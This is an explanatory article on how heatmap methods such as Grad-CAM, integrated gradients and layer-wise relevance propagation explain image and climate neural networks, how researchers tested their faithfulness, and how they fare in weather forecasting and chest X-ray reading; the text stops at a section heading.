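# Explaining deep learning in professional use: from benchmark images to working decisions

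## How heatmaps are made and how they were tested on benchmark images

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples. Developers collect inputs with known answers, such as photographs labelled "dog" or "fireboat", and adjust the numbers inside a neural network (its weights) until the outputs match the answers. The trained network may predict very well, but nobody wrote down the rules it follows, and people can't tell why it gave a photograph a particular label by reading its millions of weights. An explanation method produces an account of why a trained model gave a particular output. For images, that account is usually a heatmap, a coloured overlay that is strongest on the parts of the image that most influenced the output. Papers also call heatmaps saliency maps, attention maps or attribution maps.

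Researchers developed most of these methods on benchmarks, which are public datasets with known answers. The best known is ImageNet, whose 2013 competition set had 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 mostly everyday categories. The same kinds of heatmap have since appeared beside chest X-rays, skin photographs and pictures of circuit boards that people use to make decisions.

### What an image classifier computes

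A colour photograph enters the network as numbers, three for each pixel. In a convolutional network, the type that most of these methods target, each layer slides small filters across the picture and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. Each filter's grid of responses is called a feature map. Between layers, a function called ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer produces one number for each category, called the class score.

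A final function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

P(c) = exp(S_c) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ)

If a classifier with only two categories gives an image a score of 2 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", the probability of "dog" is 88%. If the "cat" score drops to −2, that probability rises to 98%, even though the "dog" score is unchanged. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw scores for this reason, as do several later methods.

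### Five ways to explain one score

An attribution method gives each part of the input a number that represents its influence on the output. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, sort the methods that produce heatmaps into two families. Perturbation methods change the image and compare the outputs. Backpropagation methods send a signal back through the network from the output score to the pixels.

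**Covering parts of the image.** To find out whether a classifier locates the object or just uses the surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus covered different parts of the picture with a grey square and watched how the output changed (*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, 2013). *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes how to turn this into a heatmap. The square moves in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom, and the change in output at each position becomes the heatmap's value there. If the dog score falls from 8 to 3 when the square hides the head, and only to 7.5 when it hides some grass, the head gets 5 and the grass 0.5. The method is easy to understand but slow, because the network has to run again for every position. Somebody also has to choose what to cover the image with. A later variant used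 patches of random pixels instead of grey.

**Plain gradients.** If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum overall, but a weighted sum approximates it near any one image. The weights of that approximation are the gradient, ∂S_c/∂x, which measures how fast the score changes as each pixel changes a little. Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient in a single backward pass and made the heatmap by taking, at each pixel, the largest absolute value across the three colour channels.

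A gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, which isn't quite what most people want from an explanation. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, objected that a gradient shows what would make an image more or less like a car, but not what in the image counts as evidence for a car. The gradient can also vanish where the evidence is overwhelming. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for the output, even though it is the only input.

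**Integrated gradients.** Their remedy was to add up gradients along a straight path from a reference input, the baseline, to the actual input. For pixel i, with input x, baseline x′ and network F:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the tiny example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The integral is therefore ½, and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change in output. The attributions always sum to the change in output, F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral.

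For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline. A different baseline gives a different map, which becomes a problem in climate science. Two methods that satisfy completeness can also disagree when they use the same baseline. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two numbers, and the inputs are 1 and 3 with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that is 1, while a rival method from the economics of cost-sharing splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that choosing between the two answers is "somewhat subjective".

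**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from the pixels to the last convolutional layer. Feature maps there respond to things like object parts, and still keep a rough position in the picture. The method computes a weight for each feature map and then a weighted sum:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Aᵏ is feature map number k, Z is the number of cells in it, and y is the score of the chosen class. The weight αₖ is the average gradient over the map, so it is positive if stronger responses in that map push the class score up. With two maps of two by two cells, and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the whole calculation fits in a small table:

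| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Feature map 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 × map 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| −0.2 × map 2 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Sum | 0.5 | −0.6 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Negatives set to zero | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The software then enlarges the four cells to the size of the photograph by blending between neighbours, which produces a soft glow down the left side, brightest at the bottom. The top right cell counted against the class, but in the finished heatmap it looks the same as a cell with no influence. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped negative values because the areas that have them probably belong to other objects in the scene, and because the maps located the chosen object less well without this step.

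A Grad-CAM heatmap is enlarged from a coarse grid. For the networks used, the grid was 14 by 14, so each of its 196 cells covered about half a percent of the picture. The heatmap's smooth contours come from the enlargement and show no detail finer than a cell.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation.** Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treated the score as a quantity to divide up. Each unit in the network passes its share ("relevance") down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

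Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₘ zₘⱼ) Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the layer above. A unit with relevance 8 that received 3 from one neighbour and 1 from another hands them 6 and 2. Nothing gets lost between layers, so the pixel values at the end add up to the original score. The trouble starts when contributions nearly cancel. Inputs of 3 and −2.9 leave 0.1 in the denominator, and the shares blow up to 30 and −29 times the relevance. Practical versions add a small number to the denominator or handle positive and negative contributions separately.

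Unlike Grad-CAM, this method keeps the evidence against a class. When Samek and colleagues applied it to a handwritten 3 and the class "9", the heatmap showed evidence against a 9 in the upper-left gap, where a 9 would have a stroke closing its loop.

Guided Backpropagation, which also matters for the tests, computes the plain gradient but sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. The resulting pictures are crisp and look rather like line drawings. Multiplying one by a Grad-CAM map gives Guided Grad-CAM, which keeps the sharp lines only around the chosen object.

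### The benchmark tests, 2013 to 2018

The earliest test used the bounding boxes that people had already drawn around objects in ImageNet images. If a network trained only on labels produces heatmaps that fall inside the boxes, the heatmaps must contain some information about where the objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used such heatmaps to enter the 2013 localisation contest and got 46.4% error with five guesses per image. The winner, trained on the boxes, got 29.9%. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest bright patch of each Grad-CAM map and got 56.5% error on the top guess, against 61.1% for plain gradients on the same network. They also used a "pointing game", in which the brightest spot has to fall on the right object and the method can reject objects that are absent. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, against 60.30% for a competing method.

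A good heatmap may need to mark areas outside the box. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly used by Sundararajan and colleagues, integrated gradients also marked the leaf. If the leaf helped the network recognise the butterfly, a correct heatmap has to mark it, even though this lowers the overlap score. Samek and colleagues made the same point with a handwritten 3. Colouring in the whole digit gives perfect overlap but doesn't explain the classification, because the missing strokes on the left are part of what separates a 3 from an 8. Overlap scores had other problems on medical images.

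Samek and colleagues therefore built a test that needs no human labels. Rank the regions of an image by the heatmap, destroy them one after another starting with the most relevant, and track the class score. A good ranking makes the score collapse early. Their summary number is the area over the resulting curve, averaged over all images:

AOPC = average of [1/(L + 1) × Σₖ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾))], with k running from 0 to L

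Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals. If the score starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.6 and then 0.3, the drops from the starting score are 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and their mean is 0.3. A poorer ranking that takes the score from 0.9 to 0.85 and then 0.6 has a mean drop of about 0.12.

Samek and colleagues overwrote squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, 100 squares per image (15.7% of its area). They used 5,040 images from each of three datasets and repeated the procedure ten times to reduce the effect of chance. Layer-wise relevance propagation performed best on all three datasets. An older method called deconvolution was second. Plain gradients were last, and on SUN397, a collection of scenes, they did worse than overwriting squares in random order. Samek and colleagues' explanation is that the classifier had been trained on a different scene collection, so its gradients on SUN397 images meant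 little.

All five researchers who made this comparison had also co-written the paper that introduced the winning method. They point out that the test does not rely on the method's defining rule, which is fair, but an independent comparison would have carried more weight. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that a photograph with noisy squares in it looks like nothing the network saw in training. The score may therefore fall because the picture looks strange, and the test can't distinguish this from a fall caused by losing real evidence. They abandoned empirical tests and argued from axioms instead.

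By 2018 researchers had a more basic worry, that some heatmaps might hardly depend on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a heatmap explains what a network learned, it should look very different once the learning is gone. They therefore took Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output end, until no learned weights were left. They redrew the heatmaps after each stage. They did the same with smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

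Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when parts of the network were made random, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change on any of the networks, however much of the network was random.

In their other check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in a copy of the training data, trained new networks of the same design on it, and compared the heatmaps with those from networks trained on the true labels. The new networks memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on their training data, but could only guess on new images. Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM again changed, while those from Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues also give a medical example. If someone assigned random diagnoses to CT scans and the explanations stayed the same, the explanations would have nothing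 to do with the link between scan and diagnosis.

The result for integrated gradients was in between. The signs of its values were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But heatmaps often show absolute values, and in those the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization. This happens because the method multiplies the accumulated gradient by the difference between the image and a baseline. With a black baseline, that difference is the image itself, so the bird shows through regardless of the gradient.

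The most damaging comparison was with an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that uses no model or training. Its output looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps. For a network with a single convolutional layer, Adebayo and colleagues showed why edges appear in the heatmap even when the filter is random. The active ReLUs around a pixel determine the gradient there, and the set of active ReLUs changes at an edge.

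*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed part of this, finding that the outcome of the weight test depends on the task. In its experiments, each picture contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these pictures because it marked the right object and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The 2018 failure therefore does not prove that its maps are unaffected by the network in every task. It is still a good reason not to trust the method on an ordinary photograph, where the map from a broken network may look the same. The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer kind of image network and reports that the heatmaps change when the weights are random.

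### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Tests that remove pixels or randomise weights help assess faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Overlap with a labelled object measures plausibility, which is how well the explanation matches what a human expert would point to. An explanation is useful if people do their task better with it than without it, which only an experiment with people can establish.

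An explanation can have one of these and lack the others. An edge detector run on a photograph of a dog produces a plausible picture with no faithfulness whatsoever. The reverse case appears in Selvaraju and colleagues. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on images from a search engine, and it did well on validation images from the same source but reached only 82% on the test set. Grad-CAM maps lit up faces and hair. The network had learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the real task: 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. No expert would call hair the right region, yet the map was useful because it was implausible. Selvaraju and colleagues balanced the training images and accuracy rose to 90%. (A simple count of men and women in the dataset would have exposed the same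 problem, and nobody tested whether developers find it sooner with heatmaps.)

Two tests of faithfulness can also disagree. Selvaraju and colleagues used 2,510 photographs to compare several methods with reference maps made by covering parts of each image. Guided Grad-CAM agreed best with the reference maps, with a rank correlation of 0.261, where 1 would be full agreement, but two years later it failed the randomisation checks. Plain gradients passed those checks, although they had earlier done worse than chance in one of the pixel-removal experiments. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, also notes that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM do well on other metrics but fail the randomisation checks. A single result therefore supports little more than the claim that a method is faithful according to that particular test.

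There was little early evidence on whether heatmaps were useful. Selvaraju and colleagues showed heatmaps to 43 online workers, who could tell which of two objects the map was for in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. Another 54 workers compared heatmaps from two networks that had given identical, correct answers, and on average they rated the more accurate network as more reliable. So the heatmaps carried some information about the quality of the network. But picking the better of two networks is a different task from deciding a case. Measuring what a heatmap adds to a decision requires comparing it with the bare prediction, which is the model's label or score shown without any explanation.

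In such a comparison, average accuracy can hide changes in over-reliance, which means following the model's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which means rejecting it when it is right. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right on 80. Shown only the prediction, a user follows 70 of the 80 correct recommendations and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, and so decides 80 cases correctly. Adding a heatmap makes the advice more convincing, and the user now follows 78 of the correct recommendations and 18 of the wrong ones. Under-reliance falls from 10 cases to 2 and over-reliance rises from 10 to 18, but the user still decides 80 cases correctly. The user's trust also rises, which a questionnaire might record as a success.

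### Do the measures agree?

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared ratings, performance and mathematical metrics in one experiment. Their 166 participants (the number in the analysis tables; the methods section says 168) had degrees in information or communication technology. Each participant saw only one kind of heatmap: Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. LIME is a perturbation method that alters sections of the image and highlights those that most affect the output. The classifier was a standard ImageNet network. For each of 12 categories, participants looked at three photographs with their heatmaps, estimated what percentage of images in that category the network classifies correctly, and then predicted for each of six more images whether the network would get it right.

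| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average miss when estimating the network's accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best value on how many of seven metrics | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. Small differences are possible, because the estimates are uncertain (for trust, by roughly a third of a point either way on a five-point scale), but no one could have told from the ratings which heatmap worked better. The Grad-CAM group did, however, estimate the network's accuracy better than both other groups. It also made fewer wrong judgements about single images than the LIME group, but its lead over the Guided Backpropagation group on these was not significant. The metrics, which covered faithfulness, stability, simplicity and overlap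 with the labelled object, favoured Guided Backpropagation.

Kares and colleagues also checked whether heatmaps that scored better on the metrics led to better estimates. Greater overlap with the labelled object was associated with better estimates in two of the three groups, as was a better score on one of the pixel-removal metrics. For other metrics, better scores were associated with worse estimates. For example, Grad-CAM and LIME heatmaps that changed more under small disturbances of the image, which the metric counts as a defect, were associated with better estimates.

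Some of Grad-CAM's advantage may be due to how the heatmaps were presented. Participants saw the Grad-CAM colours over a clearly visible photograph, LIME over a faint one and Guided Backpropagation over none, although the original photograph was always displayed above. The experiment also had no group that saw the prediction without a heatmap, so it ranks three kinds of heatmap but doesn't show whether any of them helped. Error rates were 37 to 40% on a right-or-wrong question, where random guessing gives 50%, so any help can't have been large.

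Kares and colleagues suggest using Guided Backpropagation when faithfulness matters most, such as in regulatory audits, though they call the evidence inconclusive. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the 2018 finding that the method's heatmaps stayed the same when the network's weights were random, because an auditor would want heatmaps that depend on what the network has learned.

### Leaving the benchmark

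Anyone can tell that something is wrong when a heatmap for a photo of a dog highlights the sofa. Many specialist images can't be checked this way. Radiologists may disagree about where a sign of disease is or how far it extends, some conditions appear as a diffuse change across a whole organ, and a map of sea temperatures may have no agreed correct region. The viewer then has to rely mostly on whether the heatmap looks reasonable, and the output of an edge detector can look reasonable too. Ras and colleagues add that practitioners can read the same heatmap differently, especially when they don't know which method produced it.

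The subject of a benchmark photograph also usually fills much of the frame, so a heatmap only needs to highlight roughly the right area. But a small lung nodule or a cracked solder joint can be smaller than a single cell of the 14-by-14 Grad-CAM grid, and the highlighted area will include plenty of healthy tissue or sound circuitry.

In professional use, someone is also responsible for the outcome. A wrong ImageNet label harms no one. But a doctor who follows wrong advice may send a patient home with a tumour, and one who rejects correct advice may do the same or order an unnecessary biopsy. The two kinds of error differ in seriousness, so a heatmap that reduces one but increases the other can do harm even if average accuracy stays the same.

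## Climate science: testing heatmaps where the right answer is known

Climate scientists train neural networks on maps of temperature, wind or moisture, and use heatmaps to judge whether a prediction rests on a sensible physical process or on a quirk of the data. Sometimes they also hope to discover a process nobody had noticed. In one study by Labe and Barnes, a network had to name the decade from a simulated map of one year's temperatures. Heatmaps highlighted the North Atlantic, the Southern Ocean and Southeast Asia. Scientists may then write about those regions as signs of climate change, so an error in the heatmap can lead them to a false conclusion about the climate. *Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) later used this study as a test case.

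Explanation methods built for photographs run on temperature maps with little alteration, because both are grids of numbers, but the results are harder to interpret. Each cell of a temperature map holds a measurement in physical units, whereas a single pixel of a photograph means little by itself. Neighbouring cells are strongly correlated, so if one patch of the Pacific is unusually warm, the next probably is too, and a network can use either. The output is often a number, such as next season's rainfall, instead of a category. The sign of an influence also matters. Scientists are as interested in warm water that lowers the predicted rainfall as in warm water that raises it, so a method that discards negative values, as Grad-CAM does, loses much of what they want to know.

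### Building a problem with an answer key

Most climate researchers had judged heatmaps by whether they looked physically reasonable. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021) objected in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* that a reasonable-looking map doesn't prove the network used the highlighted regions. They built an artificial climate problem in which they knew each cell's contribution in advance.

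The test began with a million generated maps of sea-surface temperature anomalies, or departures from the normal temperature for the time of year. Each map had 458 ocean cells of 10° by 10°. The values were random, but the correlations between cells came from real monthly observations, so the warm and cool patches had realistic shapes.

Next they computed an output for each map, standing in for something like a region's rainfall:

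F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each function Cᵢ depends on one cell. It is made of straight segments, with the slope changing at five points, and equals zero when the cell is at its normal temperature. A patch of ocean can therefore have a large effect when it is warm and hardly any when it is cool, an asymmetry that climate scientists know from El Niño and La Niña. Neighbouring cells have similar functions. Because the output is the sum of these functions, cell i contributes Cᵢ(xᵢ) relative to a map of normal temperatures. If the ocean had three cells that contributed 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, the output would be 0.4 and the correct heatmap would show those three contributions.

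They then trained a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from all units in the layer below, on 900,000 of the maps and their outputs. On the other 100,000, the network accounted for slightly more than 99% of the variation in the output, compared with 65% for a linear regression. The accuracy had to be this high because the answer key describes the formula, so it applies to the network only if the network has learned that formula.

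Finally, they correlated each method's heatmaps with the true contributions, where 1 is perfect agreement. Four methods averaged about 0.8: integrated gradients, the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation, the gradient multiplied by the input, and setting one cell at a time to zero. These methods are closely related mathematically, and two of them are identical for networks with ReLUs, so the four scores are not independent successes. A popular variant of relevance propagation that passes on only positive contributions did worse. It gives every region the sign of the final prediction, so in one map it marked the Atlantic as having raised the output when the Atlantic had lowered it.

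Plain gradients averaged almost zero.

### Sensitivity, contribution and the baseline

The gradient scores very poorly because it measures how sensitive the output is to each cell, while the score is based on how much each cell contributes to the output. Sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input. A contribution is in units of output and always depends on a baseline, here the normal temperature. Suppose one extra degree in a cell raises the output by 2. If the cell is one degree colder than normal, the gradient is +2 but the cell's contribution is −2. If the cell is one degree warmer than normal, both are +2. Anomalies are negative about as often as positive, so over many cells the agreements and disagreements cancel.

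The formula y = 2a − 3b illustrates the difference. At a = 5 and b = 1, y = 7. In a linear formula like this one, each input's contribution is its weight multiplied by its distance from the baseline.

| Calculation | a | b | Sum | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −3 | – | How much does y change if one input rises by 1? |
| Contribution from baseline (0, 0) | 2 × 5 = 10 | −3 × 1 = −3 | 7 | Why is y 7 and not 0? |
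| Contribution from baseline (4, 0) | 2 × 1 = 2 | −3 × 1 = −3 | −1 | Why is y 7 and not 8? |

Let a and b be the temperatures of two regions, with long-term averages of 4 and 0. A scientist who wants to know where another degree of warming would have the larger effect needs the gradient, which ranks b first. The total of 7, however, comes mostly from a. And y is lower than in an average year because of b, whose warmth lowered y by more than a's warmth raised it. The last row of the table matches the gradient only because both inputs are one unit above average. If a were 7, its contribution from the same baseline would be 6.

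Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, showed how much the choice of baseline matters on a realistic task. They used 80 simulations from one climate model, covering 1850 to 2100. Their network took a 10,512-cell map of one year's temperatures from a single simulation and predicted that year's global temperature averaged over all 80. This required filtering out natural fluctuations such as El Niño, which differ between simulations. On ten simulations kept out of training, its average error was 0.068°C. They then explained a single prediction, 15.4°C for the simulated year 2022, using four different baselines.

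| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Difference to explain | Regions with the most influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | +15.4°C | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| Year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

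With the zero baseline, the heatmap mainly shows that the tropics and subtropics hold a lot of heat. Someone who took it for a map of global warming would miss the Himalayas and wrongly pick out much of the deep tropics. The heatmap that does concern warming uses 1850–1880 as its baseline. Surprisingly, the high latitudes contribute little to that heatmap, although they warmed a great deal. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there fluctuate too much to be a reliable guide, but they didn't test this.

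They ran every test with both integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, which approximates the average change in output from adding an input to each possible combination of the others. For any one baseline, the two methods produced almost identical maps, probably because the network was tiny and the task nearly linear. In these tests, the maps depended far more on the baseline than on the method. Geoscience papers at the time typically didn't mention their baseline.

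Relevance propagation and the gradient multiplied by the input use zero as the baseline unless someone modifies them. Zero means normal conditions if the data are anomalies, the freezing point of water if they are in degrees Celsius, and absolute zero if they are in kelvins.

### A convolutional network changes the ranking

A few months before their baseline study, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) tested heatmaps on convolutional networks in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*. They drew 500,000 small black-and-white images of circles and squares and trained a network to decide which shape covered more area. The network was right more than 99% of the time. In the answer key, every pixel of a square counts +1 towards "squares", every pixel of a circle counts −1, and the background counts zero.

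| Method | Sea temperatures, fully connected network | Circles and squares, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Relevance propagation, basic | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Relevance propagation, positive only | lower than basic | 0.1–0.2 |
| Relevance propagation, composite | not tested | 0.8–0.9 |
| Deep SHAP | not tested | 0.5–0.6 |

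The figures for sea temperatures are averages over 100,000 maps. The figures for the shapes come from a few example images, though Mamalakis and colleagues report a similar ranking over many. The highest-scoring method, composite relevance propagation, uses the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers and the basic rule in the layers after them, which yields smooth maps with the right signs. The test probably favored this method, because every pixel of a shape has the same true value and a smooth map therefore scores well. But a network could also estimate the size of a square from its edges, and then a correct heatmap would mark the edges.

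In the second test, Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel, much as one might convert temperatures from kelvins to degrees Celsius. They adjusted the first layer of the same trained network so that all its predictions stayed exactly the same. Gradients and Deep SHAP gave similar heatmaps to before. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline, the gradient multiplied by the input and most forms of relevance propagation now marked only the outlines of the shapes, because the interior pixels had become zeros and these methods assign no relevance to an input of zero.

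For a more realistic task, they used simulated weather maps on which experts had marked atmospheric rivers, long narrow bands of moist air. A deeper network classified each map as containing none, one, or two or more. Integrated gradients, among the best methods in the sea-temperature test, produced uninterpretable noise. In deep networks the gradient can jump almost at random from one pixel to the next, which adds noise to every method that relies on it. Composite relevance propagation and Deep SHAP gave clearer pictures, with wind patterns near the two rivers that the experts had marked. Mamalakis and colleagues concluded that the network had recognised the rivers. That conclusion is weaker than anything from the circles and squares. It is evidence of plausibility, in the sense used earlier, because it depends on one map, a network with 62% accuracy, and the heatmap's resemblance to what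 experts expected to see.

### Ranking methods without an answer key

Bommer and colleagues doubt that any answer key can be exact, since a network may reach the right output by a different route from the formula. Correlated cells make this likely. Suppose two neighbouring patches always have the same temperature, and the true output is twice the temperature of the first. A network that adds the two temperatures predicts equally well. When both patches are one degree above normal, a faithful heatmap of that network shows 1 and 1, but the answer key has 2 and 0, so the correct heatmap gets a poor score. The sea-temperature results may reflect a similar problem. The same method averaged about 0.8 on the neural network but only 0.55 on the linear regression, which had learned the formula less well, so the scores depend on the model as well as the method.

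Their alternative was to score heatmaps on five properties that need no known contributions. A robust heatmap hardly changes when someone slightly disturbs the input, and one with low complexity concentrates the relevance in a few cells. They also tested faithfulness by overwriting cells, localisation by overlap with a region chosen beforehand, and randomisation by disturbing the network's weights, much as earlier researchers had done with photographs. They converted each result q into a skill score. For measures on which zero is perfect, it is

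S = 1 − q / q_random

where q_random is the result for a heatmap of random numbers. If random numbers get 0.8 and a method gets 0.2, its skill is 0.75.

Bommer and colleagues trained a fully connected and a convolutional network on the decade task, using 40 simulations of the years 1920 to 2080. For the fully connected network, all the methods had similar robustness scores, between 0.85 and 0.93. Integrated gradients, basic relevance propagation and the gradient multiplied by the input were the most faithful, with scores up to 0.6. Plain gradients and their smoothed versions were less faithful but responded more strongly to changes in the weights. No method scored best on every property, so the ranking depends on which property matters to the scientist. Bommer and colleagues would use basic relevance propagation for this network and add a gradient method as a second view.

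Composite relevance propagation, which did best on circles and squares, lost much of its faithfulness on the convolutional network. Bommer and colleagues think it gives up faithful detail in return for simpler and steadier maps. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so neither refutes the other, but success on circles and squares is not enough reason to use the method on temperature maps.

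The evaluation measures also have weaknesses. All methods scored poorly on localisation in the North Atlantic, and Bommer and colleagues suspect they chose the wrong region. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, question whether robustness is always desirable. Near a tipping point, a tiny change in conditions produces a large change in outcome, so a correct explanation should change too. They also object to overwriting cells one by one, because this creates weather that could not occur.

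### From artificial problems to weather forecasts

Higgs and colleagues wanted a test case between invented formulas and real weather. They used the Lorenz system of 1963, three equations that describe a simplified flow of heated fluid and are a standard example of chaos. The system's state traces a path shaped like a butterfly. Its near future is easy to predict on either wing, but close to the centre a tiny change determines which wing comes next. They trained a network to forecast a short step ahead, which it did almost perfectly, and derived from the equations how strongly each variable should influence the forecast. They derived three versions, to match the definitions used in three families of methods: gradients, methods with a built-in baseline, and methods with a chosen baseline.

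For every method except the positive-only form of relevance propagation, the sizes of the influences correlated strongly with the matching reference (0.86 to 0.99) and weakly with the others (0.19 to 0.33). Much of the disagreement between heatmaps therefore comes from differing definitions, as in the example with a and b.

The study also found that the explanations agreed least with the physics on the wings, where the forecasts were best, so good forecasts did not guarantee physically correct explanations. Errors grow slowly on the wings, so a network can misrepresent what influences what and still forecast well, though the link between instability and forecast error was fairly weak (a rank correlation of 0.23). Because the references describe the physics rather than the network, the heatmaps may well have correctly shown a fault in what the network learned.

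Real weather has no exact equations to check against, but some traditional forecasting systems come with a program, called an adjoint model, that calculates how a forecast responds to small changes in the starting conditions. Scientists can compare a neural network's gradients with the adjoint model's results. Higgs and colleagues review two such comparisons, which had opposite results. Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) found that the strengthening of the storm Xynthia depended on the same narrow band of moisture in both a neural network and a physics-based model. Tian and colleagues (2026) found that GraphCast, a neural weather model, overestimated the influence of moisture roughly tenfold and lacked the upstream pattern that physics predicts. GraphCast's gradients were numerically exact, so these errors came from the model itself.

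Both comparisons concern gradients. Heatmaps of contributions have no equivalent check in a working forecast model, and their success on synthetic data only partly carries over to one. Synthetic tests show that a method can recover the right contributions when the network has learned the right function and the baseline suits the question. Depth, correlated inputs and a change of units can each distort the result. Nobody has yet measured how much correlated inputs distort heatmaps in full-size weather models, though Higgs and colleagues cite early synthetic experiments by Krell and colleagues (2025) that suggest the effect is significant.

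### What forecasters want from AI guidance

Unlike a climate scientist, a forecaster on shift must decide whether to rely on the guidance for today's forecast. Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, interviewed 16 forecasters at the US National Weather Service about one of two new models, one of which predicts the probability of severe hail. They asked how forecasters' trust depended on the model's type, training, input variables, performance and developers, and on interacting with its output. A heatmap addresses few of these factors. Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML*, held structured interviews with 29 forecasters between October 2021 and July 2023. Interviews can show what forecasters want to know about a model, but not whether an explanation improves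 a forecast.

*Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025) started from users' requirements and proposed showing three kinds of information: how well the model performs for each type of rainfall, which inputs influenced a prediction, and how likely the prediction is to be correct at each point on the map. Only the second is a heatmap in the sense used here. The researchers looked for sample cases in which the heatmaps agreed with meteorological knowledge, which again tests plausibility. They also collected users' opinions on three prototype screens.

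## Chest X-rays: whether heatmaps mark the disease

Radiologists can outline the diseased area on a chest X-ray, although nobody has a formula for how much each pixel should contribute to a diagnosis. Many large vendors of chest X-ray software display a marked region next to the model's finding, and radiologists will naturally assume that it shows where the disease is. Comparing these regions with experts' outlines tests whether that assumption is safe.

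In October 2022, a team led by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, Matthew Lungren of Stanford and Adriel Saporta of New York University published a comparison of this kind. Harvard Medical School described it for the public in *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. The team called its collection of outlines CheXlocalize.

### Outlines, points and a human benchmark

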